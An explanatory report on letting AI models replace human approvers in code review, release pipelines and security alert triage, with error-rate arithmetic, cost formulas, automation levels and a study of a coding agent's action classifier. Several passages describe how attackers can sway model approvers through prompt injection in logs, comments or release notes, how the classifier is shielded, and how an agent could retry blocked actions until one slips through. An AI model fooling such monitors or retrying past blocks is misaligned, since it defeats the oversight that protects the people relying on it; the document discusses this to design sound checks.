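# Replacing human approval with AI models in security operations and software release pipelines

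## What approval points are for

An approval point is a step in a workflow where work stops until a person or system with the authority to approve it lets it continue. At software companies, a developer's change to a program waits until a colleague approves it, and a finished version waits until someone approves its release. Security teams have approval points too, such as when an analyst decides that an alarm was harmless and closes it, or decides that an attack is under way and cuts a machine off from the network.

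For a long time, people made the decision at nearly all of these points, with some help from automated tests. Some companies now let an AI model decide. A model approver is an AI model whose verdict is enough to let work continue without a person. An AI tool that leaves comments for a human reviewer is not a model approver, but the two are easy to confuse in adoption figures. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that 93% had seen an AI bot comment on code they were reviewing. That figure does not measure how much code went ahead without human approval.

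### A code change, from laptop to production

Suppose a developer working on their own machine rewrites two dozen lines of the code that resets customers' passwords, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting review. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens next at Google, where the median change was 24 lines.

Automatic analysers check the code first. Many do static analysis, which searches the source code for flaws without running it. The author or a reviewer can dismiss a warning by clicking "Not useful". Other checks, such as style rules and test suites, block the change when they fail, unless the developer overrides the failure. Dismissals and overrides are approvals, though people rarely list them as such, and the code's own author may give them.

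At Google, a reviewer reads the change, comments on it, waits for the author to respond and marks it "LGTM", for "looks good to me". The change needs approval from someone who owns that part of the codebase and from someone who has shown they know the programming language's conventions. One reviewer is usually enough to meet both requirements. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours.

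After approval, the change merges into the shared code, and the CI/CD pipeline, an automated sequence that runs after each change, builds, tests and releases the software. The tests often include dynamic analysis, which checks the running program for flaws by sending it inputs. Many companies then want a named person to approve the release. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's final step, a staged release. The new version goes to a small share of users or machines, engineers watch the measurements, and the release widens only if these stay normal. If a person decides whether to widen it, that decision is another approval. Staging limits the reach of a mistake, meaning how many systems, people or records a wrong decision would affect. If something breaks, a revert undoes the merged change.

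### An alert, from sensor to closed case

In security operations, the path begins with a sensor, such as a program on every company laptop that records what other programs do. It might record a script copying stored passwords. A central system collects these records and uses rules to turn some of them into alerts for the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them.

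*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 reviews an alert first and either closes it or passes it on. Closing it is an approval, since it lets the activity behind the alert continue. Tier 2 investigates, and tier 3 does forensics and searches for attackers who haven't triggered an alert. If an attack looks real, someone has to decide whether to contain it, for example by isolating a laptop or disabling an account. That also stops an employee from working, so many teams reserve the decision for a senior analyst or the system's owner. The *incident response* guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, divides an incident into detection, response and recovery. During recovery, someone has to approve letting the machine back onto the network and closing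 the case. If the suspect is an employee rather than an outsider, someone also has to decide whether to open a case against that person.

Analysts under pressure also write suppression rules, which hide all future alerts of a given type. By writing one, an analyst approves thousands of future events without seeing them.

An unread pull request only delays the code change, but when an alert goes unread, the flagged script has already run and the attacker may still be active. Ndichu and colleagues therefore measure the share of alerts that never get a decision separately from the share that get a wrong one.

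### The jobs that one approval does

People usually justify approval steps by the errors they catch. For code review, the evidence that catching errors is the main benefit is rather thin. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. They then sorted 570 review comments by hand and found that 78 (14%) were about defects, mostly small logic errors. Five of the 78 concerned security. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 developers about a change that had just been reviewed. Two said that the comments had found a bug, though all 44 agreed that code review was valuable.

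Comment counts probably understate the effect of review, because an author who expects a reader is likely to fix problems beforehand. Still, 44 developers were satisfied with review even though it found only two bugs, which suggests that it has other benefits too.

One purpose of approval is to authorise an action. When the owner of a payments service approves another team's change to it, they agree on behalf of the people who must run the code that the change should go in, even if their review found nothing wrong. A test cannot give that agreement. *Modern code review*, a published summary of the Google study, lists "gatekeeping" as the expectation when the author and reviewer are in different teams, and education and accident prevention when they are teammates. In a security operations centre (SOC), the equivalent is permission to take a server offline.

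Requiring approval also deters sabotage. Managers told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to change code "secretly". If every change needs a second person, an employee who wants to plant a back door needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Auditors call this separation of duties, the rule that no single person or account can both make a sensitive change and approve it. Deterrence can work even when reviewers catch very little, as long as the would-be offender expects someone to look. It fails if the person making the change controls the approver, for example because they can edit a model approver's instructions.

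Approval points also help keep people accountable. Engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) described review as a check that holds them to their colleagues' expectations. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) compared peer review with review by a language model. It found that a team shares accountability for the code in peer review, but when the model reviews, each engineer answers only to their own standards. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) argues that a tool cannot bear responsibility, so a company that hands the judgment to one remains responsible and may find it harder to determine who in the company is to blame.

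One purpose of code review is to spread knowledge of the code. The early employee who introduced review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was code that other developers could understand, and that review would also ensure more than one person knew each part. This benefit may already be shrinking. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% disagreed. Respondents split 43% to 38% on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, which was not a significant difference. One interviewee would not fully automate his reviews because they were his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

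An AI model that replaces a human approver can take over the search for errors without doing the approver's other jobs, and the loss may go unnoticed for a while because those jobs leave few traces in the data. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the boldest case for replacement. He claims that AI agents can serve every goal of review, and he lists four: finding defects, checking style, transferring knowledge and maintaining team awareness. The list omits authorisation and deterrence, and his argument does not address team awareness. For knowledge transfer, he proposes that an agent write explanations when code merges. These could be better than a hurried colleague's remarks, but nobody has to read them, whereas a reviewer has to engage with the change. Monperrus does keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally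 accountable.

### Two ways to be wrong

An approver's errors can be counted. In a batch of 100 alerts or pull requests, 10 might be harmful. The approver stops some items and lets the rest through.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Let through | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of harmful items before any check, here 10%. A false positive is a harmless item flagged as harmful, and here there are 9. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the approver approves, here 2 of 10, or 20%.

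Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge an approver. This one is right 89 times in 100, but one that approved everything would be right 90 times.

False positive percentages also need checking, because writers divide by different totals. The approver in the table stops 10% of harmless items (9 of 90), yet 53% of what it stops is harmless (9 of 17). *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites more than 17,000 alerts a week for a typical company's SOC, over 51% of them false positives. That percentage is a share of alerts, and the share of harmless activity that sets off an alert must be far smaller.

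The biggest problem is the low base rate of attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If the approver in the table reviewed a million alerts at that base rate, it would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones but also stop 99,990 harmless ones. Only about one stopped alert in 1,250 would be real, even though the approver's error rates had not changed. Ndichu and colleagues credit the security researcher Axelsson with showing, more than two decades ago, that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector overwhelms its users with false alarms.

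### Four kinds of approver

A human approver needs context above all. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Reviewers who lack that understanding tend to comment on what is easy to spot. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts facing a long queue of alerts skim by severity, rely on the tool's severity rating and suppress whole classes of alert. A person's errors therefore vary with workload and familiarity, and the same person may judge the same case differently on another day.

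A deterministic check is a fixed rule or test that always gives the same answer for the same input. It needs a condition that someone can state exactly, such as that the tests pass or that the change touches no file on a protected list. As Adams and colleagues point out, checks on file paths, metadata and size limits cannot determine what a change does, so they may hold up a huge but trivial clean-up and pass a small change with a logic error. The check also repeats its errors, so an engineer who finds the fault can fix it once for all cases. However, anyone who knows the rule can try to evade it.

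A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a change or event is to cause harm. The model needs a history of past items with known outcomes, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is stopped. In an example Adams and colleagues give for the score used at Meta, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that go on to cause incidents, six times as many as picking at random. Because the score would still miss the other 40%, Meta puts other checks around it. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on handling alerts, adds that purely statistical models can break down on novel patterns. This matters for new attacks because there is no history of them.

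A language model can read the changed lines themselves, or the alert and the logs around it. Along with that material, it needs instructions on what counts as safe and the background a colleague would know. Meta's model sorts each part of a change into safe categories (dead code removal, added tests) or risky ones (logic errors, security holes). It accepts the change only if it classifies every part as safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

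Missing background is a common source of error. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI tools work poorly in old codebases, where they cannot easily distinguish current patterns from abandoned ones. Monperrus concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a model may silently approve, and that a model reviewing code from its own family may share the blind spots that produced the flaw. His remedies include using several independent models and sending uncertain, failed or blocked automated decisions to a person. He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", but a language model can return different verdicts on the same input. Attackers can also sway the verdict through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model reads, such as a log entry or a code comment. Ndichu and colleagues want evaluations of such tools in SOCs to measure resistance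 to prompt injection and how often the tools invent facts.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI agents now write code faster than colleagues can read it. At Meta, the amount of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled in a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one reviewer comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

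Reverts did not become more common there, which is somewhat reassuring. But He and colleagues warn that reverts don't capture incidents or gradual decay in the code. Counting reverts can also only help assess how well errors are found.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly found that, across tens of thousands of merged pull requests per quarter, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. Wordier code would also lower that ratio, so the drop is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because people with the longest queues are more likely to use it.

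Security teams had more alerts than they could read long before AI agents arrived. More code will probably mean more scanner findings, and agents that log in and run commands can set off sensors much as employees do.

Companies and standards bodies have set opposite rules on human code review. StrongDM, a software company, forbids it in the instructions it gives its coding agents, which Newman and colleagues quote. The Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, require it for every pull request.

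## Breaking a workflow into decisions and sorting them

A reviewer who clicks "approve" has usually decided whether the code is correct, whether the team wants it, and whether it may ship now. StrongDM's ban on human code review and Debian's demand for it both treat these as one decision. Tests can settle much of whether the code is correct, but only the people responsible for the product can say whether they want the change, and the shipping date may depend only on the calendar. To get a useful answer about whether AI can take over code review, a company therefore has to consider each decision separately.

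### The decision inventory

A decision inventory lists every step at which work could stop, including dismissals, overrides and suppression rules. The best way to compile it is to follow a few real cases from start to finish, since official process charts tend to leave those steps out. For each step, the team records six things, shown here for an invented alert about an employee's login from a new country.

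| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The alert and the employee's login history |
| Decision | Close the alert or pass it to tier 2 |
| Who decides now | A tier 1 analyst |
| Evidence used | The logs, the travel calendar, a message to the employee |
| Time allowed | 15 minutes |
| What follows | If closed, the session continues and nobody looks again. If passed on, a tier 2 analyst spends about an hour on it |

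The evidence row is easy to fill in carelessly. If the analyst settles most of these cases by messaging the employee, a model that sees only the alert and the logs faces a harder decision than the analyst does. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, would add a named human owner for every AI output. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field, but recording an owner takes little effort and establishes in advance who investigates a bad verdict.

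Once the team has the list, it looks for entries that contain several decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a rule for how far to split them, called "contract-first decomposition". Under this rule, the team delegates a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the team keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. For example, "Is this change safe?" might become "Do the tests pass?", "Does it touch the login code?" and "Does it send data anywhere new?"

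Some questions stay hard to verify no matter how finely a team divides them. Whether customers should see a new button is a matter of preference, and Tomašev and colleagues leave highly subjective tasks to people. Splitting can also hide a danger that arises only when changes are combined. One change might add a debugging page, and another might remove the login requirement from debugging pages. Each could pass every check when reviewed alone, so someone or something still has to review them together.

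Breaking a workflow into decisions takes effort. Tomašev and colleagues propose exempting short, predictable, low-stakes tasks from formal delegation because the overhead isn't worth it. Correcting a typo in a comment, for example, probably doesn't need six entries.

### A library patch in twelve decisions

Most programs include third-party libraries, packages of code that other people write and publish. When someone finds a security flaw in one, the publisher usually issues a fixed version, and a public advisory names the affected versions. A scanner checks a company's list of libraries against the advisory and flags any affected versions. Installing the fix can involve twelve decisions. The assignments below suit a company with good tests and staged releases.

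| Step | Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the program include an affected version? | Deterministic check | Comparing version numbers settles it |
| 2 | Can outsiders reach the flawed code? | Model | It takes reading the company's code, and the answer only sets the deadline |
| 3 | Is the download the exact version that the advisory names? | Deterministic check | Its cryptographic fingerprint either matches or doesn't |
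| 4 | Does the new version contain anything hostile? | Model, with fallback to a person | Few teams can read every changed line of a library |
| 5 | Does the program build and pass its tests? | Deterministic check | The tests give a clear result |
| 6 | Does the new version change behaviour that the tests don't cover? | Model, with fallback to a person | It takes comparing the release notes with the code that uses the library |
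| 7 | If the company's own code must change to fit, is that change correct? | Person | The update is no longer routine, so the record of routine updates says little about it |
| 8 | Does the team want the update? | Person, once, through a standing rule | The owner can agree in advance to every fix that passes steps 1 to 6 |
| 9 | May it ship now? | Deterministic check | The release calendar and the list of open incidents settle it |
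| 10 | Should the staged release widen? | Deterministic check | Error rates and response times have agreed limits |
| 11 | Is the flaw gone from production? | Deterministic check | A new scan finds the old version or doesn't |
| 12 | If no safe update exists, should the program keep running? | Person | Someone must weigh lost business against an attack of unknown size, and answer for the choice |

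In a routine update, no person has to act unless a model is unsure or a check fails. The owner still authorises the change through the standing rule in step 8.

The consequences of an answer can matter more than the difficulty of the question. At step 2, a model that wrongly decides that outsiders can't reach the flaw delays the patch by a few weeks. If the same answer cancelled the patch, the error could leave the flaw in place for years, so a person should confirm the answer. The designer can often make a decision safe to hand to a model by changing the decision's consequences, without improving the model.

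Everything here depends on step 5. Thoughtworks' *Automatic merging of dependency update PRs* recommends merging library updates automatically only where the pipeline runs extensive unit, functional and performance tests as well as security scanning, and the team is fully confident that a successful run means the software is ready for production. *Securing Dependencies* (2025) examined projects that use Dependabot, a GitHub tool that opens pull requests for library updates, and found that those with tests and automated pipelines were more likely to merge its security updates. The tests may not be the cause, since well-tested projects may also be better maintained. The study also found that developers who rejected an update often fixed the flaw by hand, sometimes over several months. Holding a patch back for human attention therefore also carries a risk.

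Merging quickly has the opposite risk. According to GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2026), brand-new releases are one of the most common ways that supply chain attacks start. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with software that victims install from someone else. Dependabot now waits until a release is three days old before proposing an ordinary update, which gives other people time to spot a bad one. It proposes security updates at once, because waiting would leave a known flaw open. Steps 3 and 4 have to make up for the protection that security updates lose by skipping the delay.

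GitHub also recommends putting many updates into one pull request. In GCToolkit, a Microsoft library, 92 of 578 recorded changes were Dependabot updates, 61 of them in the latest twelve months. Grouping ten updates replaces ten reviews with one, and this is compatible with splitting up decisions if every update in the group raises the same questions. If a group mixes routine updates with one that changes how passwords are stored, a reviewer may approve them all because most are routine.

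### Six criteria for sorting

The decisions best suited to automation are those whose outcomes someone can check easily and soon afterward. A broken build shows up in minutes, but a back door may stay hidden for years, so a month without problems is weak evidence that the approval was right. The check also has to be independent of the approver, so a model that approves changes shouldn't write the tests for them.

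It also matters whether someone can undo the result. Tomašev and colleagues class deleting a database and sending an email outside the company as irreversible, and flagging a database entry as reversible. Undoing an action may not undo its effects. For example, reverting faulty code doesn't recover the customer records that leaked while it ran. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that autonomous incident response has no formal safety guarantees when an attacker manipulates it, and calls for limits on execution that prevent cascading or irreversible failures.

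Reach is harder to judge for a machine than for a person, because a machine repeats its mistakes. If a model approves 400 updates a day and a blind spot goes unnoticed for five days, the result could be up to 2,000 bad approvals. Their combined reach could be large even if each affects only one small program. Releasing updates in stages limits the reach of each bad approval. A daily cap on automatic approvals also limits how many can accumulate before someone notices the blind spot.

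An attacker may be able to influence what the model reads. A company's own test results are fairly hard for an outsider to forge, but release notes, emails and log entries can contain prompt injections. A model that reads such text can safely be allowed to block an item, because an attacker who tricks it into letting the item through is no better off than if the model weren't there. Its approval should not be the only barrier. Letting the model block items still carries some risk, since an attacker could trigger false alarms to delay a patch.

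The team needs enough past cases to measure an approver's error rate. If an approver makes no mistakes in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of harmful items, the team therefore has to test it on about 300 harmful items, and it has to catch them all. At the SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, roughly one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack, so it would take about three million alerts to collect 300 harmful ones. A decision that comes up twice a year will never produce enough cases for this test.

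Finally, a law, contract or standard may require a person to make the decision, and the other five criteria can't override that requirement. The inventory should quote the rule exactly, because people often remember rules as stricter or looser than they are.

Adding the criteria into a single score would be a mistake. A database deletion might be easy to check, small in reach and well documented, and still be a bad candidate for AI approval because nobody can reverse it. Taking a backup first would make it reversible, and is usually a better use of time than arguing over the score.

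### When review costs more than it saves

For decisions that pass these criteria, a short calculation shows whether human review is worth its price. Let q be the probability that an item is harmful and L the average loss when a harmful item gets through. Approving everything automatically costs qL per item. A review costs c, and reviewers miss a share m of the harmful items, so with review the cost per item is c + qmL. Automatic approval is cheaper when

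qL < c + qmL

Subtracting qmL from both sides gives qL(1 − m) < c. The left side is the loss that reviewers prevent, and the right side is what they cost. Dividing by L(1 − m) gives the limit:

q < c / (L(1 − m))

If a review costs $50, a harmful change costs $100,000, and reviewers miss half of the harmful changes, automatic approval is cheaper when fewer than 1 change in 1,000 is harmful. If reviewers miss 90%, it is cheaper when fewer than 5 in 1,000 are harmful. The case for automatic approval gets stronger as reviewers miss more, so a team can't apply this test if it hasn't measured how many harmful changes its own reviewers miss.

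The review cost should include the cost of waiting. If holding a patch for a day adds $200 of risk from the unpatched flaw, c becomes $250 and the limit at a 50% miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. AI doesn't necessarily make review cheaper. Bara points out that a model can take seconds to produce a 20-page report that a person needs hours to check.

The calculation is more useful for groups of items than for a whole workflow. In Adams and colleagues' example for Meta's risk score, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that later cause incidents. Suppose that 0.2% of all changes are harmful. Then 1.2% of the risky tenth are harmful, compared with about 0.09% of the rest, which is just under the 0.1% limit. Reviewing only the risky tenth would cut spending on review from $50 to $5 per change and raise expected losses from $100 to $140. The company would come out $5 ahead per change,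 though a slightly wrong estimate could reverse that. The larger gain is that people would review a tenth as many changes and might review them better.

The test fails when the loss is irreversible or has no clear upper bound. Suppose a harmful change usually costs $1,000, but one in 10,000 costs $1 billion. The average loss is about $101,000, nearly all of it from an event that probably doesn't appear in the company's records. A team that took L from those records would use $1,000 and, with reviewers who miss half of harmful changes, accept a harm rate of 10%. An average is also of little use to a company that a $1 billion loss would bankrupt. For such decisions, it makes more sense to put a hard limit on what any approval can do.

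Estimates of q, the harm rate, can also be wrong. A run of 500 harmless changes is consistent with a harm rate as high as 0.6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 in a row. The record also comes from a period when people reviewed the changes, and developers take more care when they expect a review. At a harm rate of 0.1% and a 50% miss rate, automatic approval and review both cost $100 per change. If removing the reviewers raised the harm rate to 0.15%, automatic approval would cost $150.

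An attacker can also choose q. Someone who learns which changes go through unread will disguise theirs to match, so a group with a spotless record becomes the most dangerous one. The useful questions are then how much damage the worst item could do if it passed, and how hard it would be for an attacker to get it through. Having people review a random sample of the "safe" group helps, because the attacker can't count on going unread.

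Even with good estimates, the calculation covers only the search for errors and assigns no value to the other jobs that an approval does.

### Levels of automation

A team can automate part of a decision and keep a person involved. The standard account of partial automation comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four types of work that a machine can take on: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each type can have its own level of automation, from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the machine decides and acts without regard to the person. A SOC might automate log gathering almost completely and still leave the choice of response to an analyst.

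Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work rather than just replacing it. They want designers to consider first how a given level of automation affects the person's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious its errors would be. When the stakes are high, they are more willing to automate gathering and analyzing information than choosing an action.

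The scale is more useful as a vocabulary than for predicting how people will behave. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move away from artificial settings.

Several recent frameworks adapt the idea to security. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers with Trusted Autonomy*, define five levels:

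| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
| 1 | Advises | A model ranks alerts by severity |
| 2 | Acts once a person approves | The system prepares to isolate a critical server and waits for an analyst |
| 3 | Acts alone, except in unusual cases | The system deletes phishing emails and isolates infected machines |
| 4 | Runs the whole process, with periodic audits | The system contains ransomware and starts the recovery |

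They also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the trust analysts place in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights are λ₁ and λ₂. Trust depends on how well the system explains itself, its past performance and its uncertainty. The illustrative values look sensible, at 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking an internet address known to be malicious and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

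The formula is unsafe to use as a decision rule because trust can cancel out any amount of risk. For example, wiping a server could be a simple task (C = 0.2) with the highest possible risk (R = 1). If the system is well trusted (T = 0.9) and both weights are 0.5, the result is 0.94, which falls in level 4. The formula also has no term for whether anyone can undo the action. Mohsin and colleagues demonstrated the framework in a simulated SOC, so it has no track record in a real one yet.

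*SecODD* (2026) centres on reversibility. It borrows from self-driving cars the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. In the lowest tier, an AI agent only prioritises and proposes. In the next, the agent can contain an attack by itself if the action stays within a set rollback limit. The organisation must then have a risk assessment, logs, an override, a means of rollback and controls on safety updates. These tiers fit the sorting criteria better than a trust score does, because good performance on reversible actions doesn't justify letting an agent take irreversible ones.

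Level numbers mean different things in different frameworks. An agent at level 2 can only make suggestions in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), but in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) it can take a consequential action once a person has approved it. A company should therefore describe in words what the AI may do. It should set these permissions separately for each kind of action, as *Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends, because the same agent may read logs, disable accounts and delete records.

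### Approval, veto and later review

Three levels on the scale used by Parasuraman and colleagues cover most of the practical choices. At level 5, the machine acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it notifies the person of what it will do and allows a limited time for a veto. At level 7, it acts and then notifies the person.

Approval, a veto window and review afterwards differ most clearly when nobody responds. Suppose that at three in the morning a system wants to isolate a laptop that seems to be sending out stolen files, and the analyst on call is asleep. If the system needs approval, the laptop stays connected and the files keep leaving. With a ten-minute veto window, the system isolates the laptop after ten minutes. With review afterwards, it isolates the laptop at once, and an analyst decides in the morning whether to reconnect it. Review afterwards is the best choice here because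 isolation is easy to reverse and any delay lets more files leave. Wiping the laptop is much harder to reverse, so the system should not do it unless someone approves.

A veto window is useful only if information that could change the decision is likely to arrive before the window closes. Dependabot's three-day wait works somewhat like a veto window in which anyone in the user community could object. Reviewing a decision after it takes effect can't prevent the first harm, but it can shorten that harm and prevent a repeat. It also lets a team check a sample instead of every case.

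A veto window can provide very little human oversight even when it appears to provide full oversight. If analysts open a fifth of the notices and catch half of the harmful actions among those, they stop one harmful action in ten, so the miss rate in the cost test is 90%.

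## How well people approve, and how to measure it

Whether a model approver is good enough depends on how well the people it would replace perform. A model that misses 10% of attacks would be better than analysts who miss 40% but worse than analysts who miss 2%. The cost test for review also needs the reviewers' miss rate. That rate should be measured under normal working conditions, with a full queue.

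### What an approval rate can't show

The share of requests that people approve is the easiest figure to collect. In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex.

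People may well approve requests without reading them, but the approval rate can't establish that. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, and someone who never reads a request approves 100%. The actual rate is lower than either, presumably because people also turn down harmless commands that they don't want. Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of prompts in March 2026. The later rise could mean that people had become more careless, or that the agent had begun to propose fewer bad commands. Similarly, a code review that ends without comments could mean that the reviewer was careless or that the code had no problems.

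Asking reviewers how careful they are is not enough to measure how well they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Someone can review code carefully and still approve a command that reads a password file, which may leave no trace in the code.

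### Four ways to measure a reviewer

Planting test cases is the most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch harmful items. The team adds items it knows are harmful to the normal queue and counts how many the reviewer approves. Approving one must not cause harm, so the team might change only the text on the reviewer's screen. With 100 planted cases, the measured miss rate (the share of planted cases approved) is accurate to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Getting within 5 points takes about 400 cases.

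The planted cases should look like real ones and turn up rarely. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an experiment in which 51 people each sorted 50 alerts into true and false alarms. Half of the alerts were false alarms for one group, and 86% were for the other. This design can show whether false alarms affect accuracy, but real attacks were far more common than they may be at work. Even the second group saw seven in 50 alerts, compared with about one in 10,000 at the SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite. People who see an attack every few minutes are probably more watchful than people who see one a month, so an exercise like this may overstate how well people do at work.

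In a blind second review, another person judges the same items without seeing the first verdict. This works on real items, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. It also allows an estimate of what both reviewers missed. If the first reviewer finds a harmful items, the second finds b, and c items appear on both lists, then the second reviewer caught a share c/a of the first one's finds. Assuming the same share holds for all harmful items, the total is

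N ≈ ab / c

If one reviewer finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). Together they found 50, so both missed about 10. This estimate assumes that the reviewers find flaws independently. If they overlook the same kind of flaw, it will understate how many they missed.

Very short review times can reveal neglect. If someone approves a 400-line change four seconds after opening it, they didn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence of care, since the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something else.

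The last method is to trace later failures back to the approvals that allowed them. These are real misses with consequences, but a team sees only the ones that surfaced, so the count gives a lower limit on the miss rate. It can't measure false positives, because nobody learns what a rejected change would have done. It may be most useful for choosing which cases to plant next.

Whichever method a team uses, the person and the model need to judge the same items. If the model is scored on a tidy set of old incidents and the person on a live queue, the difference between their scores mostly reflects the difference between the items.

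### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is a model approver that has had unusually extensive testing. Anthropic launched it in March 2026 and made it the default on several plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward.

Auto mode automatically allows file searches, file reads and routine edits inside the project, which developers can inspect later through version control. It sends shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. It also suspends any standing permission broad enough to let arbitrary code skip this check, such as permission to run any Python program.

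The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so these can't lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool output either, which keeps out prompt injections in files and web pages. A separate scanner looks for these injections and warns the agent. With so much withheld, the classifier sometimes lacks context it needs. If the agent asks to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. By August, Anthropic had restored some context, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public.

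The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate because there were far fewer interruptions.

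The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion, turning off logging and skipping review on shared systems. The classifier then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, are hard denials, which the classifier should never approve even with the user's permission. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

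When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false positive usually leads to one extra attempt. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person for approval. In unattended runs, it stops the process. These limits keep an agent from trying variations until one gets through.

### One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions

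For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it had no dangerous effect.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also published how the two sets of verdicts overlapped, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

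| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might want to require approval from both a person and the classifier. Here, that would have cut missed commands from 116 to 110, but a person would have had to answer every prompt. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as everything else, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. They stopped six, presumably because most of what people noticed was also easy for the classifier to catch.

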